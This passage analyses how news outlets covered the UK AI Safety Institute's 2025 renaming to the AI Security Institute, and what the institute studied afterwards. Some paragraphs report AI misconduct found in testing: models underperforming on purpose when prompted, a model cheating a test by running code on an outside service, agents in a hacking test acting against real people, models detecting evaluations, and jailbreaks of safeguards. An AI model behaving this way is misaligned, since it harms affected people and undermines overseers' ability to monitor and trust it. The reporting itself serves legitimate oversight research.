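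The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* reported that the government had "ditched" Sunak's ambition to lead on responsible AI. It cited the press release, the refusal to sign in Paris and the text of the Anthropic agreement. It noted that the agreement isn't legally binding and doesn't prejudice later purchasing decisions, and that the institute had tested Claude before release only a few months earlier. All of this concerns the government's general attitude to AI companies, and the article gave no evidence that the institute would do less testing. It also quoted the sentence about the most serious risks without explaining how that fitted a retreat.

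This reading lasted until at least November 2025, when *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, described 2025 as the year in which Britain "shifted its policies away from AI safety" to align with American priorities. It treated the refusal to sign in Paris and the new name as parts of the same shift.

The Press Association, the British news agency, presented the change as a narrowing of the institute's remit. Several outlets carried its report, so The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* and LBC's story of the same title are the same piece of reporting. The agency contrasted Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" with his department's sentence on bias. It also summarised the existing remit as crime and security plus wider effects on society,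 the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safeguards. These details made it one of the more useful reports of the day. However, it changed the department's "will not focus" to "would no longer focus", which implies that the institute had focused on bias before. The agency also reported, in its last sentence, that Britain had refused to sign in Paris because of harder questions about "national safety", where the government had said "national security".

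Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* has the subheading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security", but the article describes a narrowing of the institute's work. It reported that the institute would now work on countering "AI cyber threats". The magazine seems to have taken "security" to mean computer security, the field its readers work in. The article doesn't mention chemical and biological weapons, the first examples in the press release. It also reversed the meaning of the reference to free speech, reporting that the institute would stop "protecting freedom of speech in AI applications", which had never been its job. McKay, in *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks*, a report for the AI news site Maginative, mentioned the weapons and described a pivot away from bias and misinformation.

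Two other reports have headlines that suggest a retreat from safety, although the stories describe a narrower remit. In *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, for the technology site eWeek, Jackson (2025) described the government as now putting national security ahead of "broader AI-related social harms". This is a choice between two kinds of risk, whereas the headline is about giving up safety for innovation. Jackson had good reason to see a change in the remit, because the 2023 launch announcement, which the story quotes, covered risks from bias to loss of control. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, for Fortune, Meyer (2025) also began with the 2023 remit and asked which parts of it were left.

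Other outlets mostly repeated the press release. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* followed it so closely that it left Kyle's announcement in the future tense. Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) also stayed close to the release. Coulter's *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand* (2025), a short report for the start-up news site Sifted, quoted Kyle's assurance but left out the sentence about bias. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, written for the public-sector technology site UKAuthority, relayed the official case and then devoted several paragraphs to a critic.

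| Report | Reading | Reports that bias is out | Quotes "won't change" | Critics quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Retreat | Yes | Yes | None |
| The Stack | Retreat | Yes | No | None |
| Jackson (eWeek) | Retreat headline, narrowing in the text | Yes | Yes | None |
| Meyer (Fortune) | Retreat headline, narrowing in the text | Yes | No | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Press Association (The Independent, LBC) | Narrowing | Yes | Yes | Ada Lovelace Institute, Full Fact |
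| Infosecurity Magazine | Narrowing | Yes | No | None |
| McKay (Maginative) | Narrowing | Yes | Yes | None |
| Say (UKAuthority) | Narrowing, in a critic's words | In a critic's words | Yes | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Coulter (Sifted) | None, apart from the headline | No | Yes | None |
| Computer Weekly | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Silicon Republic | None | Yes | Yes | None |

None of these reporters said in their own voice that the change was just a relabelling. That claim came from Kyle, and three of the reports left out the sentence in which he made it. Meyer's report in Fortune was one of them, though it quoted the sentences immediately before and after. Meyer did quote Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, making much the same claim, so Fortune's readers still heard the government's side.

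Most of these outlets also left out the best clue to whether testing would continue. In the press release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would "continue to work closely" with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities. Fortune, Sifted, Maginative and Infosecurity Magazine quoted Amodei on public services but omitted this statement. Computer Weekly, which copied the release most faithfully, included it. One company's promise isn't much evidence, but unlike the adjectives in the headlines, it bears on access to models.

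### Fortune and the loss of control

On the first day, Meyer reported in Fortune that the institute was no longer watching societal risks, and wrote that it also "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". If that inference had been right, the change would have gone well beyond bias, because many people who used the term "AI safety" saw loss of control as the main reason to have an institute.

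The press release gave Meyer grounds for the inference. Every danger it names comes from a person, such as a hacker, a fraudster or someone building a weapon. In it, Kyle refers twice to people who would "look to use" AI against the country. The phrase about the most serious risks could cover a system that escapes its operators, but the release does not make clear whether the department meant to include one. Meyer hedged the inference with "appears" and also asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on AI getting out of control, but the published story contains no answer.

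Kyle's speech in Munich did mention losing control of AI. After listing chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the subjects the institute's scientists were researching, he added, "They want to understand how AI could undermine human control." He later cited the warning in Bengio's International AI Safety Report that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

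Fortune was wrong about what the minister wanted the institute to study, but Meyer could hardly have known. The story first appeared at 7:01 p.m. on 13 February in New York, one minute past midnight in London on the day of the speech. That suggests reporters had received the press release in advance, under embargo until midnight. Fortune updated the page the next morning to add comments from the Ada Lovelace Institute and correct the spelling of a name, but kept the line about AI running amok.

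Most of the blame belongs to the department, which omitted a subject the minister called catastrophic from the document reporters were most likely to use. But none of the eleven reports in the table quotes the speech, even those written later in the day. The Stack and eWeek attribute words to Kyle in Munich, but those words come from the press release and aren't in the published speech. The Press Association listed "the risk of AI becoming autonomous" among the things the institute "currently also covers", which could easily make readers think the institute was about to stop covering it.

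Kyle repeated the speech's warning about risks from the models themselves in his letter and his written statement, though without the word "catastrophic". This suggests the line wasn't a slip, even though he had opened the speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". In the statement he also said the institute would be "critical to this mission". Ministers choose what they want people to hear, so the speech alone doesn't show what the institute would work on, but the AI Security Institute later listed control and autonomy among its research areas.

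### The plan that supposedly left out "safety"

Some reporters also cited the government's plans from the month before as evidence of a retreat. TechCrunch reported that words such as "safety" did not appear at all in the Plan for Change, which it described as the government's January plan for AI. Jackson wrote, more mildly, that a different document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, was "scarcely mentioning safety".

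The two plans are easy to confuse. The UK government's *Plan for Change* sets targets for the whole of government, such as building 1.5 million homes, putting 13,000 more police officers and support staff into neighbourhoods and shortening hospital waits. Its official summary doesn't mention AI, so if the word "safety" is missing from the plan, that isn't evidence about AI policy. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the January document, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), at Kyle's request. In a foreword to the government's official response, published the same day, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that AI would "turbocharge every mission" in the Plan for Change, which makes sense only if the two plans are separate documents.

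The word "safety" appears in the Action Plan more than a dozen times. One section has it in the title, and recommendation 23 is to "continue to support and grow the AI Safety Institute". Clifford wanted the institute to expand its research on testing models, basic safety and "societal resilience", and to have more money for grants to outside researchers. Jackson's "scarcely" is fair as a matter of proportion, since most of the 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and getting people to use AI.

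TechCrunch's claim may have come from a third document. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the press release that launched the Action Plan, repeatedly mentions the Plan for Change and seems to treat the two almost as one. The government's own part of the release doesn't contain the word "safety", but further down an executive from the software company Salesforce praises the plan for its emphasis on "transparency, safety, and collaboration". A reporter working from this release could easily have got both the name and the word count wrong. McKay also called the January blueprint the "Plan for Change", while Infosecurity Magazine and Computer Weekly described the Plan for Change correctly.

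The mistake matters because the real Action Plan is evidence against a retreat. In January the government said it would take forward all 50 recommendations, and a month later it renamed the institute it had just agreed to enlarge. The launch announcement gives some support to reporters who sensed a new tone, because it shows ministers promoting AI to the public with hardly any mention of danger a month before the government announced the new name.

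### What the critics objected to

The criticism that reporters quoted most came from Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute. UKAuthority printed it at length. Birtwistle accepted that protecting national security is an essential duty and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He thought that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed study.

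Birtwistle first argued that the harm is already well known, citing the International AI Safety Report, which describes bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as established harms of AI. Ministers could not easily dismiss the report, because Kyle used it in Munich to warn about the models themselves and the institute provided the report's secretariat. The Press Association reported Birtwistle's second argument, that after scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, there was a "real risk" that neglecting such problems would turn people against AI.

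Kyle had also appealed to trust, saying in Munich that security helps growth because businesses will only use AI if they can trust it. Birtwistle's version seems to me at least as plausible, because most people are more likely to encounter AI when claiming benefits or applying for a job than in a bioweapons plot. But neither argument shows which public body should do the work. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government had any plan for bias outside the institute, and Fortune asked who would monitor the problem but got no reply before publication. The letter naming the two programmes is dated 24 February, ten days after the first stories appeared.

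His organisation also had a stake in the matter. In 2023 the government had said that the new AI Safety Institute's tests of societal impacts would build on the work of bodies including the Ada Lovelace Institute, so his organisation knew well what the government had promised.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations", three days after he criticised the refusal to sign in Paris. He told the Press Association that if the government lost interest in the data that companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about it alone. The February press release doesn't mention training data, but the founding document had proposed tools for analysing it for bias, and the 2023 launch announcement used the same example. Dudfield was right that the government had once promised something of this kind,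 but he gave no evidence of how much of it the institute ever did.

The AI Now Institute made a different criticism, which none of the eleven reports included. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the group's chief AI scientist, raised concerns about the partnership with the defence laboratory and did not mention bias. She took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI by its armed forces and security services. She argued that such models are open to cyberattack and that an enemy might be able to extract sensitive information from their training data. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would give unsafe systems official approval.

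Khlaaf was asking for more security work, in the founding document's sense of protecting AI systems themselves. Her reading of the partnership with defence scientists goes further than the announcement does. The department had said that the scientists would help to assess the risks of advanced AI, and Kyle said they would look at its "dual-use scientific capabilities". Neither statement describes a plan to put chatbots into weapons. But she also wrote that such testing must be "insulated from industry partnerships", and the press release supports that worry, because the government had just announced a partnership with a company whose models the institute tests. A separate team ran that partnership, which helps, but the team and the institute both belonged to a government that now wanted the company's products to succeed in Britain.

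### Had the focus always been security?

Hogarth answered the critics in advance, saying in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" and that its scientists evaluate "serious risks to the public". Kyle made the same argument in his written statement.

*UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement by Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, said the rebranding "achieves little" because the institute's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks" such as biological weapons and cyber threats. Bhatti saw the change as a relabelling and criticised the government for it. Her think tank would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to help organisations put AI to use. Because she was a critic from outside government, her agreement with Hogarth about the institute's focus carries some weight, though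 her statement gives no evidence for it.

The 2023 documents only partly support his claim. Two of the four areas for early testing, dual-use capabilities and safeguards, are security by almost any definition. The government also argued then that only a state could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. But the other two areas were societal impacts and loss of control. Hogarth's own quotation in the UK government's launch announcement is about work to "advance AI safety" and doesn't mention security, though I wouldn't put much weight on it because quotations in press releases are mostly ceremonial.

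The institute's first-year work is better evidence. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. It listed five targets for the tests: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, safeguards, and "the impacts on society". It said the institute focused particularly on "the gravest of risks". The review mentioned persuasion and manipulation, and research grants on risks to society, but not bias or discrimination. Meyer pointed out, however, that the institute had invited grant applications on subjects such as AI reinforcing social biases in transport or emergency services.

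Bias was part of the institute's remit but only a marginal part of its work, so Kyle's statement that the work "doesn't centre on" it was probably accurate in February 2025. Hogarth's "from the start" is harder to defend, because the government had promised to examine every kind of risk and had built tests for effects on society, which go beyond security. Whether his claim holds for loss of control depends on what he meant by "security". If it means protection from human attackers, the institute had clearly done more than that, and Meyer was right to ask what would happen to the rest. If it includes protection from the AI itself, as Kyle implied in his speech, Hogarth was mostly right, and the new name could cover everything the institute had been testing except some of its work on society.

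Ilott and Leung had written that the government planned to put the institute "onto a statutory footing", meaning an Act of Parliament would establish it, and they called this critical to its power and independence. Kyle did not mention the plan in the press release, the speech, the letter or the written statement. This was another possible sign of retreat, but he may have thought the plan didn't belong in an announcement about a name. Of the eleven reports, only Jackson's mentioned the promised bill.

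## What the British institute did after the renaming

Soon after the renaming, Politico noticed that the institute's website had changed too. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* repeated this the following week, reporting that several changes in wording matched themes in Vance's Paris speech, but it didn't quote any of the changes.

The institute's 2023 founding document promised tests of "societal impacts", while its May 2025 research agenda refers to "societal resilience". An impact is something AI does to people, and resilience is how well they withstand it, so the new phrase shifts a little of the responsibility from developers to everyone else. The change in wording alone doesn't show that the institute dropped any of its work.

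### The remit after February 2025

The AI Security Institute's agenda lists six areas of risk. Three concern misuse: cyberattacks, other crimes, and "dual-use science", where a model that is good at scientific tasks could help someone do harm. The fourth, autonomous systems, includes AI "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". The fifth, societal resilience, covers risks that emerge as advanced AI spreads through the economy and society. The sixth, human influence, includes the use of AI to manipulate people. Bias and discrimination are not among the six, though the institute noted that the list might change.

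The February press release described only dangers from people with bad intentions, but three months later the institute's own list included dangers that could arise without anyone intending harm.

Official descriptions of the institute varied with the speaker. In its *Performance report* for 2024–25, Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) stayed close to the February line and said the new name reflects a focus on risks to national security. That October a minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered a parliamentary question headed "AI Security Institute". Her examples of its work were cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. This list covers loss of control but neither of the two societal areas.

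The AI Security Institute soon went back to using the word "safety", if it had ever stopped. In December 2025 it described itself as "dedicated to AI safety and security research", and DSIT used nearly the same words in its annual report for 2025–26. A reporter who read only these later descriptions could not easily have guessed that the government had deliberately removed "safety" from the name.

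### Money and staff

The institute's technical team grew from more than 30 researchers in May 2024 (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*) to over 100 staff in 2025–26 (DSIT report for that year). Some of that growth probably came before the renaming, so the figures don't show whether the new name affected recruitment. But they do rule out the sharp cuts one would expect if the renaming had been a retreat.

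The budget is harder to follow from year to year. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute was reporting £66 million "per financial year", with long-term commitments and priority access to public computing power worth more than £1.5 billion. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues reported £100 million, but that appears to have been a founding sum rather than one year's budget. Comparing the two would suggest a cut of a third that may never have happened. Finding out whether the budget fell would require the institute's spending for each year since 2023.

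The institute also funds research through grants. After the renaming, the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund offering grants of up to £200,000. Its subjects included preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, which can happen without an attack. A larger fund, the Alignment Project, supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The institute says its grant funding for research into solutions totals more than £15 million.

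In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, the institute's parent department, and began setting up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take twelve months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". He asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. The reorganisation threatened to disrupt the institute's work, but it was unrelated to the renaming.

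### Loss of control

The day after the agenda appeared, the AI Security Institute's alignment team published a more detailed plan, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. It concerns AI systems that are "not under human control" and pursue a course of action that could do egregious harm. The team wrote that no known technical remedy is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence. For each promising approach, the team plans to sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Gaps in the argument then become research problems for specialists in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science.

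The team may have planned this work before February, so the agenda doesn't show whether Kyle changed its direction. But it counts against Meyer's guess in Fortune that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok", because the institute had a team and a published plan for that problem three months after the renaming.

The AI Security Institute's main publication of 2025 was its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose opening page has the words "Safety Security Opportunity". According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report draws on two years of testing and covers autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence as well as hacking, biology and chemistry. More than half of those two years came before the renaming, so the report partly covers work the institute did under its old name.

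Its best-known result is about safeguards. Testers timed how long it took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system. The report was fairly reassuring about loss of control. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises it as finding that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when a tester prompted them to, but that there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

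In a 2026 study, the AI Security Institute looked for models that cheat in its tests. The researchers used a monitor to detect attempts, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many it missed by checking it against examples they had already identified by hand. They treat their counts as lower bounds. In one case, a configuration error had made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The institute reported no damage and no leak.

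In a more serious incident that August, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task during a test of hacking ability and took "sustained action against real people", according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by the beginning of October. Because no human attacker was involved, the incident was a failure of safety by Lin and colleagues' definition. The remedies were tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests and a review of test design, most of which would be familiar to any security department.

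A second line of work examines whether people will still be able to supervise AI systems as those systems improve. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts and mapped the ways oversight might weaken. The institute then looked for signs of this while testing new models before their release. It published the results on 2 December 2026 as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, alongside a technical paper.

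Developers often use one AI system to monitor another, reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. A system is "monitorable" to the extent that this catches its undesirable behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96 percent of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is less reassuring than it looks. The institute's post states that "Alignment is not solved".

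On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the next day he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), the directors warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called themselves highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) added that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham then proposed four principles for an international discussion, the first of which was human control. He also credited Sunak with establishing "the AI Security Institute",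 although the institute did not have that name while Sunak was in office.

### Persuasion and other effects on society

The institute's research on persuasion suggests that it kept studying misinformation after the renaming, although several reporters concluded in February 2025 that it had dropped the subject along with bias. Its largest persuasion study appeared in the journal Science and was still featured on the institute's homepage in October 2026. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, the researchers used 19 AI models to argue about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

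The study found that extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to each listener or making the model bigger, which many people fear will make AI persuasive. The methods worked by getting the model to pack in more information, and where they raised persuasiveness they also tended to lower accuracy. The result is close to what people mean by misinformation, and it arose without any attack. The participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine in an experiment, so the results don't show how many votes a chatbot might change.

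The AI Security Institute followed with smaller projects in 2026. In April, according to its list of posts, it published work on reducing sycophancy, some models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June it released RealityTest, a set of text and speech tests in five languages that check whether an AI system admits to being one when a user asks.

The societal resilience team has a wider brief than its name suggests. The AI Security Institute said it set up the team partly because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools were undermining learning in schools. It also cited the failures that AI agents might cause in financial services, and wrong outputs that human operators rely on in critical national infrastructure. The Center for AI Policy had worried about such malfunctions on the day of the renaming, and the British institute kept them in its remit,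 at least on paper.

Some people who wanted protection from everyday harms are still dissatisfied. In a debate in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Her complaint is about the institute having no veto, and it had none under its old name either.

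### Access to models

The institute studied 16 models in its first year and about as many in its second, for a total of more than 30 by December 2025. DSIT reported that the institute had secured access agreements with the major developers. In May 2026 the institute added an agreement with Microsoft that covered dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. It also tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

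All of this depended on goodwill, and in September 2026 the American government interrupted it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed Politico's report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said that these were "American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) named the other models in question as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

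The White House then reversed its decision, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the real gap may have been longer, especially as Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared. By November the institute was again testing Anthropic's models before release, as its tests of Mythos 5.2 show.

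An interruption in early testing is one sign of a retreat, but here Washington would have been the one retreating. The interruption is also weak evidence against the idea that Britain gained much by adopting language the Trump administration liked, since the name chosen in February 2025 did not protect the institute's access nineteen months later.

In 2024 the government was planning a law that might have given the institute the power to make companies share their models. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no such legal power, but they thought it had been "highly effective". The missing law seems the best evidence in the British record for a retreat, although it concerns the institute's powers and not the risks it studies.

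### Where the work on bias went

The six risks in the 2025 agenda do not include bias or privacy, which the 2023 document had listed together. Both are also missing from the longer account of its work that the AI Security Institute was giving in mid-2026, although that account does include other social questions, about people's views and autonomy.

In February 2025, Kyle named two programmes, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the work on AI assurance. His written statement, "AI Security Institute", described both as things his department was already doing, so neither was a new programme for tests that the institute was giving up.

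AI assurance could include tests for bias, but the plan that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe is mainly about building an industry. In its 2025 roadmap for that industry, the government set out to professionalise the market, with an £11 million innovation fund, and estimated that British assurance firms could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. A company might pay one of these firms to test a hiring tool for bias, but the roadmap, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it, makes nobody responsible for testing the tool if the company chooses not to.

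In 2026 the department that Kyle had said would do this work ceased to exist. Some of its programmes may well have survived the move to the new ministry, but no public body clearly took over Sunak's promise to examine new types of AI for bias. Birtwistle's doubt about whether the government had a plan for this has proved better founded than most comments made in the week of the renaming.

### What later coverage did with the first verdicts

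None of the outlets that interpreted the change in February 2025 seems to have gone back to confirm or correct its story. UKAuthority came closest in May 2025 with *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*, which repeated the official explanation for the new name. The article listed autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence among the subjects of the research agenda, but didn't mention that these went well beyond the examples in the February press release, or that the list left out bias.

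By the autumn of 2026 reporters had other questions. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Kelly described the institute's task as research into "AI model safety", and the Reuters story on the American reversal called its work "safety testing". Neither seems to have been making a point, as "safety" was still the natural word for the work.

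### Risk by risk

| Risk | After the renaming | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and dangerous science | Testing continued on a similar or larger scale | Relabelling |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | The government announced a dedicated team | None: this was an addition |
| Loss of control | A published agenda, grants, and tests that led to public warnings | Relabelling |
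| Persuasion and wider effects on society | Research continued under new headings | Mostly relabelling |
| Bias and discrimination | Gone from the institute's lists, with no clear successor | Narrowing |

The change looks large compared with the 2023 remit, because the government dropped bias, one of the harms the public was most likely to encounter. But bias had only ever been a marginal part of the institute's work, so few tests may have stopped in 2025, and Britain mostly gave up its stated intention to run them.

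## June 2025: the United States renames its AI Safety Institute

In February 2025, American reporters predicted that layoffs would destroy the US AI Safety Institute. The layoffs largely missed it, and on 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and published a list of its duties. Unlike the British press release, his statement was detailed enough to compare line by line with the centre's earlier orders, but news reports rarely made the comparison.

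### Forecasts of the end

The first bad sign came on 7 February, when Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the government had cancelled the institute staff's trips to the Paris summit. It had also cancelled plans to send other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, though two members of the White House science office were still going. So the story doesn't show that anyone had singled out the institute. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced at about the same time that she was leaving.

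On 19 February Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was preparing to cut 497 people, roughly one in seven of its employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running a programme to bring semiconductor manufacturing to the United States. Axios did not say how many people the US centre would lose, but wrote that it "is gutted", as if the cuts had already happened.

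New federal employees are usually on probation for a year, and the administration was dismissing people who were still in that period. The US centre was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. A day after the first report, Axios (2025) acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the administration objected to the centre's work or was just firing whoever was easiest to fire. The difference matters for the retreat reading because dismissals by date of hire could have emptied the centre without anyone in government deciding that the risks of AI were unimportant.

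David Meyer, who had covered the British renaming for Fortune the week before, went furthest. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the US centre now seemed "effectively done for", though further down he wrote more cautiously that the cuts "may prove fatal". He also pointed out that the cuts did not fit Lutnick's remarks at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. Lutnick had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and wanted it to set light-touch AI standards that the rest of the world would follow. In hindsight, his remark about standards was the article's best clue to the centre's future, because standards came first in the description of its new role.

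Meyer also repeated an error about Britain. He wrote in Fortune on 20 February that the UK institute had explicitly said it would stop working on AI-fuelled disinformation, but the British press release didn't mention the subject. Some reporters had guessed on 14 February that the institute would drop this work.

The people Meyer quoted mostly defended the US centre on grounds of national security and competition. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, though his group had complained six days earlier that AI policy was narrowing towards harms with a clear perpetrator. Green-Lowe presumably chose the argument most likely to work on a Republican administration, but it was also an argument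 for a security institute.

### What came true

On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 percent of the number first reported. According to Axios (2025), 42 worked in the semiconductor offices and none was on the technical staff. By May Axios was saying that the US centre had narrowly avoided major cuts.

The February reports may still have been right about the plan. The Hill, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that some employees had been told verbally to expect dismissal but that officials had not yet decided how far the cuts would go. Axios and Fortune were reporting a decision that the administration could still change, and later did, but they wrongly wrote as though it settled the centre's fate.

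Two other forecasts were more accurate. After Vance's speech in Paris, observers told Axios that they expected the institute's focus to change even if it kept all its staff. Axios also reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, planned to reintroduce a bill renaming it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Members of both parties had supported changing the name before Vance spoke, so the word "safety" was already at risk in Congress. The administration eventually renamed the institute without a bill and chose a different name.

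A former senior Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm in the short term, but that it would be dangerous for the government to see less of what the most powerful models could do. This concern was more useful than the question of whether the centre would survive, and it suggests checking whether the June statement still let the centre examine models, under whatever name.

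### Two meanings of "bias"

In March Wired reported on new instructions to the centre's research partners. Three months later, Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* (2025) recalled the report but said the instructions had gone to the centre's own staff. According to Capacity, the instructions were to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the systems under evaluation, and "America First" efforts such as testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position". In April, Whitford's *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (2025), written for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the president's directive had begun to reach both government scientists and their outside partners. It added that political pressure on NIST's science was nothing new.

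In the British argument, "bias" had meant discrimination, such as a hiring tool rejecting caregivers, but the American instructions used the word to mean political slant in a model's output. The two kinds of bias need different tests. An auditor can test for discrimination by giving a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or race. An auditor testing for political slant has to give a model political questions and compare its answers with what someone considers neutral.

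The British and US governments moved in opposite directions on whether scientists should judge bias. Kyle had said that British scientists should not decide what counts as bias, because they were not politicians. A month later, the US government was asking scientists to do something very close to that. Both countries had dropped discrimination, but the US still used the word "bias", so a report that both had dropped "bias" would have been only partly right.

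### The name that almost kept "safety"

On 29 May, five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a different name from the one Lutnick announced. Two sources said the administration intended to make the change within days. One had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the centre kept largely the same responsibilities, including dealings with other countries.

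If the sources were right, some officials were willing to keep the word "safety" until very late, which makes it harder to argue that removing it was always the purpose of the change. The draft also shows that the administration had considered a new name without planning much new work, which supports the view that the change was a relabelling. But Axios did not publish the draft, so there is no way to check whether whoever took "safety" out of the name also changed the list of duties.

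Axios added that the administration's funding for NIST would be a better guide to its priorities than the institute's name. That was good advice, though in June the evidence on funding was mixed. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget, but Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that the outline of the president's budget kept funding for AI research.

### What Lutnick said

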